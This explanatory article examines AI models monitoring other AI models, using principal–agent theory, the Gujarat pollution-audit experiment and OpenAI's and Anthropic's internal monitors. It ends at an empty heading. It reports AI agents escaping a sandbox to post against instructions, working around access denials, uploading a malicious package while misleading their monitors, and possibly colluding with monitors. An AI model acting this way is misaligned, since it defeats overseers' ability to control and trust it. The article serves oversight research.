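# When AI systems become part of the institutions that oversee them

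## What does it mean for an AI system to oversee another?

AI oversight of AI is the use of one AI model to check what another does or produces. The companies that build the most capable models now rely on it every day. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI agents write more than 90 per cent of the code it adopts. Other Claude models read the records of what such agents did and flag anything suspicious, and Anthropic's researchers read a small selection of the flagged records. If an agent slips a flaw into the code and the Claude model reading the record does not flag it, probably nobody will look at that record again.

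An overseer is a person or system that checks another's conduct and reports on it, and the overseen model is the AI model being checked. Auditors, compliance officers and regulators have traditionally done this work, and people trust them in large part because they are independent of those they check. An AI overseer is often much less independent of the model it checks. In the Anthropic case, both are Claude and come from the same company.

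### The basic terms

In this field, a model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever it receives. A simple chatbot takes a question, writes an answer and stops. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. It might run a command, look at the result, edit a file and try again. A transcript is the record of what an agent read, wrote and did in one run. Transcripts can be very long. In its 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic described runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each.

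A transcript may include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Overseers want to read it because an action alone can be ambiguous. An agent that opens a password file may be fixing a login bug or stealing credentials, and its written reasoning may reveal which. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, also recommends the method but warns that it misses some misbehaviour.

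One of Anthropic's incidents shows how an agent's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. During a security exercise, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing, incorrectly, that its surroundings were a simulation. When Anthropic later tested its new chain-of-thought monitors on the incidents, they caught the others but missed this one because they accepted the agent's reasoning.

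A monitor is an AI model that reads another model's activity and flags what looks wrong. A judge is an AI model that scores another model's output against a standard, such as honesty. The same model can do either job, depending on its instructions.

The miss rate is the share of real violations that an overseer fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it does flag. Both can seem low and still cause problems when violations are rare. Suppose a company produces a million transcripts a week, and ten of them contain a real violation. A monitor with a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent will flag eight of the ten, plus about a thousand innocent transcripts, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged transcripts contains a violation. The company doesn't want its staff to read a thousand transcripts to find eight, so it adds a second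 model to filter out false alarms. If the second model also discards a quarter of the real cases, only six of the original ten reach a person, and the miss rate of the whole chain is 40 per cent, twice that of the monitor alone.

An overseer's miss rate is much harder to measure than its false alarm rate, because someone sees the false alarms but not the misses. Pistillo and his co-authors, most of them at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, want companies to plant flaws deliberately and count how many get past both the monitors and the people behind them. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly tests airport screeners by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests probably overstate the overseer's performance, since people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

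A monitor's miss rate, even when measured accurately, covers only the transcripts the monitor receives. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) therefore want outside evaluators to ask whether monitoring covers the activity that matters, whether the flags are reliable, and whether the right people review them.

### Four jobs

Monitoring means reviewing activity as it happens or soon afterwards. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its after-the-fact monitoring now covered most internal use of its frontier AI agents.

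An auditor starts with a question and looks for evidence, sometimes by provoking the model under test. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report includes material from an "automated behavioral auditor" and summaries written by a judge model.

Moderation means deciding whether a particular message or action may go through. For example, AI classifiers are meant to block dangerous biology content in conversations with Claude, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging for contractors.

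Compliance checking compares conduct with a rule. Shark's *AI auditing AI* mentions financial firms that use AI to double-check whether their fraud-detection models flag activity consistently and without bias.

The jobs overlap, and people who study supervision divide them differently. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for operational measures that work before or during a system's use, mainly to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for work done at the level of policy or after the event. A filter that blocks a message would count as control, and a review of last month's transcripts as oversight. This distinction is useful for engineers, who need to know whether a safeguard can stop a failure or only discover it. The everyday sense of oversight, which includes both, works better for the question of who checks whom.

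### When a tool becomes part of the institution

Plenty of software helps people oversee things without being an overseer. An auditor who reads a whole transcript and asks a model to explain one unfamiliar command is using the model as a tool, because the auditor has seen the evidence and has a fair chance of noticing a bad explanation.

An AI system becomes part of the institution when it determines what people see, or when its decision stands unless someone overrules it. Anthropic's monitors meet the first condition, because staff start from what the monitors flag. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that meets the second, because it can pause an agent's session until the user lets it continue.

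Whether an AI system is a tool or an overseer affects who can catch its mistakes. A person sees a tool's mistakes and can correct them. Once the system becomes an overseer, its mistakes become the institution's, because the people later in the process either lack the information to notice them or have no reason to look.

An AI system still makes the decision when a person only signs off on it. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person's whole job is to approve a decision a computer has already made, which gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight". They contrast this with decision support, where the person makes the substantive decision every time.

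They also use the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. A manager can treat it as two systems, one checking the other, or as a single system that includes a person, and the choice affects how the company documents and manages the line. Similarly, an AI agent and its monitor look like a worker and an overseer when treated as two systems, but like a product with a built-in self-check when treated as one. A self-check gives a regulator much weaker evidence of oversight.

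A keyword filter is a hard case for the first condition. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The other 472 million or so went no further. Taken literally, the test makes the filter part of the institution, because it determined what Claude, and any person after Claude, would see. Yet it seems odd to call a pattern match an overseer, since the people who picked the patterns made the judgement, and anyone who reads those patterns can work out what they will miss. The test therefore also needs to require that the sorting depend on judgement that nobody wrote down beforehand.

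The Claude review of the 9.2 million transcripts meets that added condition, and so does the "agentic search" (a search by AI agents) that Anthropic used for an earlier, hastier scan of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and one of the missing runs contained a fourth incident. Reading a list of keywords could not have revealed the gap, which Anthropic found while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator.

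When a model drafts an auditor's summary, the auditor still signs the result and can open the full record at any time. Whether this makes the arrangement safer depends on what the auditor reads. An auditor who reads the record first is using the draft only to save typing, but one who reads only the draft will learn only about the events the model included. The software and the signature are the same in both cases, and an auditor could shift from the first to the second during a busy month without anyone deciding to change the process.

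There is some reason to expect drift in that direction. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's flagged transcripts already go through automated filtering and AI summarising before a person reviews them. They also cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly favouring. Without a baseline, that figure doesn't measure the agent's influence, because some of those people would have picked the same option anyway. A more direct check would be to plant an error in the draft summary and see whether the auditor catches it. Pistillo and colleagues propose this kind of test for people who approve AI agents' proposals.

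### Why institutions do it

AI systems are used to oversee other AI systems mostly because there is too much for people to read. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, according to two company disclosures that Pistillo and colleagues combined. At half an hour per transcript, reading just the flagged ones would take 50,000 hours a week, or the full working time of 1,250 people. There are several hundred unflagged transcripts for every flagged one. Outside investigators have the same problem. Charnock and colleagues note that those who examined how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents.

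Human reviewers are also short of time, and the shortage gets worse as the rest of the work speeds up. Say a task takes eight hours to do and two to check. If AI agents cut the eight hours to one, the total falls from ten hours to three, and checking goes from a fifth of the total to two-thirds. Engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. Checking is then the obvious thing to speed up next, and a company racing its competitors will feel strong pressure to do so. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Pistillo and his co-authors expect that human reviewers will either approve work without properly checking it or hand still more of the review to AI.

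Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, adds that AI auditors don't tire and can test a model in ways people couldn't by hand. Manheim and Homewood point out that people approving changes to complex software often can't tell what the changes will do, and even its own developers may not be able to. To improve oversight, an AI has to do better than the review people would actually have done, which may be a skim or no review at all.

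All of this leaves open the question of who audits the auditor, which Shark calls the infinite regress problem. He concludes that people must stay in the loop at some point. He also worries that an auditing model may repeat the biases of the model it audits, instead of finding them, if the two were trained on similar data. That risk depends on how much the two models have in common.

### The ties between overseer and overseen

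An overseer is independent if it has no ties that would change what it looks for, finds or reports. An AI overseer can have ties that no human auditor has had. They are listed below from closest to loosest.

| Tie | What the two share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The whole working record, including the reasoning so far | An AI agent reviews its own code before finishing the task |
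| Same weights | The learned numbers that fix how a model behaves | A fresh copy of the agent's model reads the transcript |
| Same family | Data, training methods or ancestry within one developer | An older Claude model reads a newer one's transcript |
| Same developer | Staff, policies and commercial aims | A company builds a separate classifier to screen its chatbot |
| Same training data | Much of the text they learned from | Two companies train their models on the same public web pages |
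| Same paymaster | A source of money | An outside auditor uses an unrelated model, and the audited company pays the fee |

An overseer that is closely related to the system it oversees usually shares looser connections with it too. Two copies of one model, for example, necessarily share a family, a developer and training data. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's own document, Anthropic's internal monitors are versions of Claude Opus, so they share at least a family with the models they monitor.

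Anthropic found a real difference between the top two rows. Its investigators showed separate instances of Claude Mythos 5 the tool outputs that the model had received during its incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. Those instances were much more likely to read the outputs as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. The weights were the same, so the difference came from what had built up in the conversation. A fresh copy is still closely related to the original, but in this case it judged the evidence more accurately.

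The ties are ordered by how much the two models share, which is only a rough guide to how much harm each tie does. The paymaster tie is at the bottom because it involves nothing technical, and it works differently from most of the others. Shared weights or data can make an overseer miss a fault, whereas money can affect which transcripts the overseer receives and which of its findings are published, even when it runs on a rival company's model.

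## What does principal–agent theory say about overseers?

Economists have long studied how an overseer's ties to the people it checks affect what it reports. Their framework, principal–agent theory, was developed for people and firms. It helps explain when an overseer is worth having and what makes one keep quiet. The theory starts from a problem without an overseer.

### The two-party problem

A principal delegates a task to an agent that has its own interests and information. Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer. The owner can't see how carefully the roofer seals the joints, which economists call hidden action. The roofer also knows better than the owner whether the roof needs replacing, which is hidden information. Both matter only because the roofer's interests differ from the owner's, since careful work takes longer and a new roof pays better than a patch.

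Paying a roofer by results encourages careful work but raises the fee. Suppose careful sealing costs the roofer $200 in extra time and cuts the chance of a leak from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. A leak would cost the owner $2,000, so careful work saves the owner $400 on average and is worth doing. A roofer on a flat fee has no financial reason to do it. If the owner holds back $1,500 of the fee and pays it only if the roof stays dry, careful work raises the roofer's expected pay by $300, which is more than it costs. However, even a careful roofer will lose the $1,500 one time in ten through bad luck, and will want a higher fee for taking that risk.

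An owner who can see the work better can rely less on luck. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that even a noisy extra signal about the agent's effort generally allows a better contract, if it adds information that the outcome doesn't contain. An inspector can supply such a signal by lifting a few tiles, but probably not by only asking the roofer how the job went, since a careless roofer would give the same answer as a careful one.

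Jensen and Meckling (1976) called the costs of this problem "agency costs." TheoryHub, an online reference on academic theories, gives their definition as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding, and the loss that remains because their interests still differ. In the roof example, these are the inspector's fee, the price of a guarantee that the roofer buys to reassure the owner, and the cost of leaks that happen anyway. The inspector is worth hiring if the fee is less than the resulting savings on the guarantee and leaks.

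### Adding an overseer with interests of its own

The inspector may also have something to gain from a false report. Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which became a standard article the following year, modelled this with three parties. The agent does the work, a supervisor gathers information about it, and the principal sees the supervisor's report but not the evidence behind it. Tirole's examples range from an investor, a broker and a firm to a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter.

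In one example, a production engineer samples the pieces a worker has made, counts the faulty ones and reports to the owner. The owner can't base anyone's pay on the true quality, only on delivery. If the engineer and the worker can't make secret deals, the owner can pay the engineer the same salary whatever he reports. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can set the worker's pay as if the owner had counted the faulty pieces.

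A secret deal between the worker and the engineer ruins this arrangement. The worker loses money when the engineer reports faults, so he has a reason to pay for a more favorable report, and the engineer earns the same salary either way. Tirole shows that in this extreme case, where the owner sees only that the pieces arrived, the engineer is useless and the owner would do better not to hire one. Tirole expects that the payment usually won't be cash. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers, and that managers struggled to get information out of them.

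Such deals fail if the overseer gains more from reporting than the agent can pay for silence. Suppose that a report would cost the worker $100. If the engineer is on a fixed salary, any bribe below $100 leaves both of them better off. A $60 bonus for reporting wouldn't prevent the deal, because the worker could offer $80, but a bonus of just over $100 would, because the worker would rather take the penalty than outbid it. If the worker can pay only in favours, and $100 worth of trouble produces favours that the engineer values at $70, a bonus of just over $70 is enough.

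Independent checks further reduce what the owner must pay for honesty. Suppose the owner has someone else recheck one sample in five and fines the engineer $200 for hiding a fault. Silence then costs the engineer $40 on average. The worker will pay at most $80 for that silence, because one time in five the worker will lose the $100 anyway. The engineer therefore gains at most $40 on average by staying silent, so a cash bonus of just over $40 is enough.

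By the same arithmetic, a tougher penalty can backfire. If the worker's penalty rises from $100 to $500 and the engineer's rewards stay the same, the worker will pay far more for the engineer's silence, and the engineer is more likely to accept. Tirole concludes that the possibility of such coalitions limits the incentives an organisation can use. He also argues that long relationships make secret deals easier to keep, which would help explain why organisations use outside consultants and civil services rotate their staff.

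*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) points out that an agent can also pay the overseer in advance not to inspect. Even a bonus large enough to prevent ordinary bribes may not prevent this. Suppose one inspection in ten finds a fault, and the bonus is $101. Each inspection then earns the engineer about $10 on average, and skipping it saves the worker $10 on average. If inspecting also takes effort that the engineer values at $3, both gain if the worker pays the engineer $8 to skip it.

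Another weakness of bonuses is that an overseer paid for each violation may invent some, or threaten to. Rewarding accuracy is safer, but it requires someone who can find out the correct answer.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo separated the two things that an auditor has to do. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote her 1981 definition of audit quality: the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written as a product, this is

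audit quality = chance of finding a breach × chance of reporting it once found.

An auditor who finds 80 per cent of breaches and reports half of those has a quality of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so six breaches in ten go unreported. If the auditor buys software that finds every breach, quality rises only to 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, the most that better detection alone can achieve. If the auditor instead still finds 80 per cent of breaches but reports 80 per cent of those, quality rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

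The two chances also affect each other, since an auditor who doesn't mean to report a breach has little reason to look for one. The second chance can be low even without a bad motive. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged eight violations in ten and a filter then discarded a quarter of those, leaving 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the violations. The filter discarded real cases by mistake, not because of any incentive, so a bonus wouldn't have helped.

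DeAngelo also argued that larger audit firms would be more independent. An auditor might bid $80 for a first-year job that costs $100, expecting to make the money back in later years as it gets to know the client's books. The client then has power over the auditor, because it can threaten to leave and take those later profits away. But an auditor caught covering for one client may lose the others, so a firm with many clients has more to lose by cheating.

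Simunic and Stein doubted parts of her argument. Nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in the way it requires, and they found the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a breach very vague. Studies comparing the eight largest accounting firms of the time with smaller ones had also been inconclusive. Whether or not her argument holds for accountants, a monitor that an AI company builds for its own use has only one client, so the risk of losing other clients offers no protection.

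### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors' incentives change. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

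The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system that ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
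|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Source of pay | The plant | A central pool |
| Amount | About 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges re-measure a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the readings match the checks |

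Each change affects part of Tirole's condition. Random assignment and central pay stopped the plant from using its most obvious bribe, the promise of future business. The unannounced checks made silence riskier for auditors. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so auditors gained more from honest reporting and couldn't earn more by inventing violations.

Under the usual system, the reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boilers, but the independent checks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the checks. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

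The reform cut that false reporting by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so better auditors probably don't explain the improvement. Better instruments can't explain it either, because auditors and checkers used the same technology and procedures. In DeAngelo's terms, the auditors could already find violations, but before the reform they had too little reason to measure properly and report what they measured.

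Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

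Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the reformed system when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses mattered on their own. Duflo and her co-authors argue that the parts also needed each other. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep filing false reports. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with checks. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The regulator still acted on the evidence, issuing new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

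### Who guards the guards?

The colleges that re-measured Gujarat's pollution oversaw the overseers, and in principle they needed oversight too. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same problem when he asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets to watch his wife. In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, Glaucon thinks it absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

In his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) pointed out that if every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, and a society has a finite number of guards. He also set out several ways around this problem.

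Hurwicz argued that an arrangement may still need enforcement even if it is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. Some economists call such an arrangement self-enforcing, but this considers only the moves that the rules allow. In what Hurwicz called the true game, people can also break the rules, and enforcement succeeds when breaking them is less attractive than keeping them. In Gujarat's usual audit system, the rules allowed only honest reports, but a plant and its auditor could do better with a false one.

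Some rules need no guard. Hurwicz mentioned car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent might be a computer with no internet connection, which limits what the agent can do without anyone judging its intentions.

Where guards are necessary, he thought some people could be trusted to do the job honestly. He called people "intervenors" if their own ethics rule out corruption and they have enough power or standing to stop it in others. He thought such people were rare but did exist, and noted that well-functioning societies try to make them judges and rulers.

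A chain of overseers can end with voters, who have their own reasons to want honest policing. If corrupt officials answer to elected supervisors, voters can remove those supervisors. Ambition can also motivate officials to stop corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage up through the ranks, until higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced those officials' careers and protected them from blame for the corruption.

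Hurwicz's least convincing solution is a circle of three guards, in which one protects the treasure and each watches the next. He said this works if being watched is enough to make a guard truthful, but that condition is most of what needs proving. The three could agree to split the treasure, and nobody outside the circle would know. A circle of AI models could fail even without such an agreement if they all made the same mistakes.

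Hurwicz claimed only that enforcement is sometimes possible, and gave Prohibition as a case where it never worked. In his more persuasive examples, the chain of oversight ends with someone who has both a reason to want honest oversight and the power to act on it. Similarly, in one of Tirole's special cases, the supervisor keeps whatever the enterprise earns after the principal takes a fixed sum, so he has no reason to hide bad work because he bears the loss. Shark argued that people must stay involved at some point when AI audits AI. Hurwicz's examples suggest that it also matters who those people are. Adding another model to the chain doesn't help much unless someone at the end of it would suffer from a failure and could do something about it.

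### Does an AI overseer fit the theory?

Principal–agent theory assumes that an overseer is separate from the agent, that pay and penalties can change its behaviour, that its errors are independent of other parties' errors, and that someone can be held liable when it fails. Any of these assumptions may be false for an AI overseer.

The most obvious difficulty in applying the theory to AI overseers is that it assumes the overseer and the overseen have separate interests. Tirole's engineer and worker need a deal because each has something different to lose. If the overseer is a copy of the model it oversees, the two may have nothing to negotiate. They might share whatever tendency led to the violation, in which case the overseer would stay silent without a bribe and no bonus for reporting would change that. Or neither might have any lasting interest in the outcome, in which case there would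 be no collusion to prevent. The theory can't settle which possibility is closer to the truth.

The principal's identity also matters. An AI company that wants to catch its own AI agents stealing credentials is the principal, and it has good reason to want an effective monitor. But when the public or a regulator wants to know whether the company's models are safe, the company becomes the agent, and its monitor looks more like an auditor chosen and paid by the Gujarat plant it audits. The same monitor could therefore serve the company well but give everyone else only weak evidence that the models are safe.

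The assumption about pay and penalties doesn't hold for AI models, which might even be good news. A model draws no salary and has no career to protect, so it resembles Tirole's engineer, who has no reason to lie when his wage is fixed and secret deals are impossible. The blog Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* accepts that AI systems don't need bribes, but argues that context can sway them as money sways human auditors. Context here includes which information reaches the auditor, which facts stand out, and what counts as success.

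The comparison with bribery is useful, but a bribed overseer knows the truth and gains by hiding it, while an overseer misled by slanted context reports what it believes. Larger rewards can therefore help against bribery but do little for a misled overseer, which needs better evidence or less exposure to the overseen model's account of itself. Training can change a model's behavior somewhat as pay changes a person's. But the developer usually does the training, so an outsider who wants a stricter overseer can't simply offer it a larger reward.

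Even an overseer with no interests of its own needs instructions, and those will have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that developers give AI systems to contracts that can't cover every situation. People fill the gaps in a contract using law, custom and a shared sense of what the parties meant, and the paper argues for AI systems that can do the same. Overseers face this problem too. A monitor told to flag "unauthorised access" has to decide whether an AI agent may use a password that somebody left in a shared file. A human auditor could rely on professional practice or ask someone.

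Holmström's result explains why an overseer's errors need to be independent of the errors made by whoever it oversees. A second opinion is valuable only for the information it adds. Gujarat's checkers went back to the plants and took fresh samples, so their readings could contradict the auditor's. An AI overseer that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it oversees will often approve that model's mistakes, so its approval is weak evidence that the work was sound.

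The last assumption is that someone can be held liable. This was true in Gujarat because an auditor could lose its certificate and its income. A model has neither, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built it or the one that uses it. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies agency law and economics to AI agents. He warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and to establish who is liable for what they do.

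Liability is even harder to arrange when one company owns both the AI agent and its monitor. Suppose a violation carries a $100 fine, and one that the monitor doesn't report to the regulator has a one-in-five chance of being discovered anyway. The company would pay $100 if the monitor reports the violation, but only $20 on average if it doesn't. For reporting to be cheaper, the fine for a concealed violation would have to be more than five times the fine for a reported one.

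## How do AI companies use models to monitor their own models?

OpenAI and Anthropic each own the AI agents that write their code and the monitors that check those agents. Both have described what their monitors read, what happens when a monitor flags something, and some of what the monitors have missed.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the AI agents that write code for its staff. These agents need watching because they can reach some company systems, read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards and sometimes try to change it (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026).

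The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. After an agent finished a session, the monitor read the whole history: the instructions, the agent's replies and chain of thought, and every tool call and its result. It looked for conduct that went against the user's wishes or broke the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it gave any suspicious case a category and severity level and alerted staff. People saw only the sessions it flagged, which OpenAI presented as a benefit for employees' privacy.

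OpenAI reported that its monitor covered 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from custom or local setups. Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately works towards a hidden goal. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, which the company's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed. OpenAI's own testers had staged many of these sessions.

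Most of the real cases involved agents that tried too hard to finish a task. One agent got an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on an approach that respected it. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them. After another model received the question "What is the time?" hundreds of times in a row, the monitor caught it writing commands that seemed intended to manipulate whoever was asking. OpenAI thought the model was extremely confused, while some readers thought it was trying to make the questions stop.

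OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, plus others, but employees report only what they happen to notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though Tarre notes that OpenAI warned the test was easier than real deployments in several ways.

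The lack of top-severity alerts is difficult to interpret without knowing what share of cases the monitor catches. If five cases of scheming had occurred, a monitor that catches half of such cases would miss all five only about 3 per cent of the time, so the lack of alerts would be good evidence that nothing so serious had happened. A monitor that catches one in a hundred would miss all five 95 per cent of the time.

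### Should the strongest model be the monitor?

After OpenAI published these results, a reader objected that the newest model was monitoring itself, so if it began to scheme, the copy acting as monitor might decide not to report it. Marcus Williams, who worked on the system at OpenAI, agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. He still thought the most powerful models made the best monitors for now, and said OpenAI checked every session several times with different monitors, including older models. He added that the main fault OpenAI saw in its models was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it.

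This last point is the strongest part of his reply. A model focused mostly on its current task has little reason to protect another copy of itself, and if its task is to find misconduct, it will probably look hard. The argument would fail if models developed goals that lasted beyond a single session, because the agent and the monitor could then share those goals. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, since a model that judges a workaround reasonable while using it may make the same judgment as a monitor.

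A weaker monitor may not understand what a stronger agent is doing, and if developers trained it on a larger model's outputs, it may have picked up that model's faults. An older model is useful as a second check to the extent that it catches violations the strongest model misses. For example, the strongest model might miss 10 per cent of violations and the older one 30 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 3 per cent, but if the older model misses everything the strongest one does, together they still miss 10 per cent.

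Anthropic has looked directly for collusion between its models. Its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* covers Claude Mythos Preview, which other Claude models had helped to grade and monitor during its development. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important problems that the models had missed, and no signs of deliberate tampering. They also had Mythos Preview act as a monitor in scenarios where a disloyal model might want to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. However, they ran only a small number of these scenarios, which were written by an AI and graded mostly by another Claude model, and Anthropic thought they were probably not very realistic.

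### From one reviewer to several layers

In July 2026 OpenAI described how judging an agent's actions one at a time can fail, because each action can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome. It had asked a model built for long tasks to post some results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark the model was working on were to post results to the website GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted them there.

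OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause the session until the user lets it continue. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. An outside judge might have rated that miss as more severe.

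The March coverage figure described only part of OpenAI's activity. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored all the training and other runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. For Astra, a stronger model, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

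In the August system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

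This gives the monitor more power than it had in March, when its flags arrived after a session had ended and led to an investigation. Under the August rule, work is supposed to stop if people remain unsure, so a false alarm can halt harmless work. The monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of what it takes to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much computing the monitoring uses overall or how much it covers.

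By late October, OpenAI had split the monitoring that GPT-5.4 Thinking did in March into layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists internal-activity detectors, a model that reviews what they flag, an AI agent that investigates further, and a deeper automated investigation before people respond. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks and audits current internal traffic. These tests can help it estimate how many cases the system misses, which it said in March it couldn't measure. OpenAI combines monitoring with alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November.

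Much of this still depends on the chain of thought being a fair guide to what a model is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites findings from Anthropic and elsewhere that it isn't always accurate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to lie in their chain of thought. One precaution is to avoid rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes there, since a model penalised for admitting to bad intentions may learn to stop admitting them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both broken this rule by accident. OpenAI found no clear harm to monitoring afterwards but couldn't rule out subtle effects. Anthropic traced its lapses to several misconfigurations and changed its systems to make such errors less likely.

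### Anthropic's two monitors

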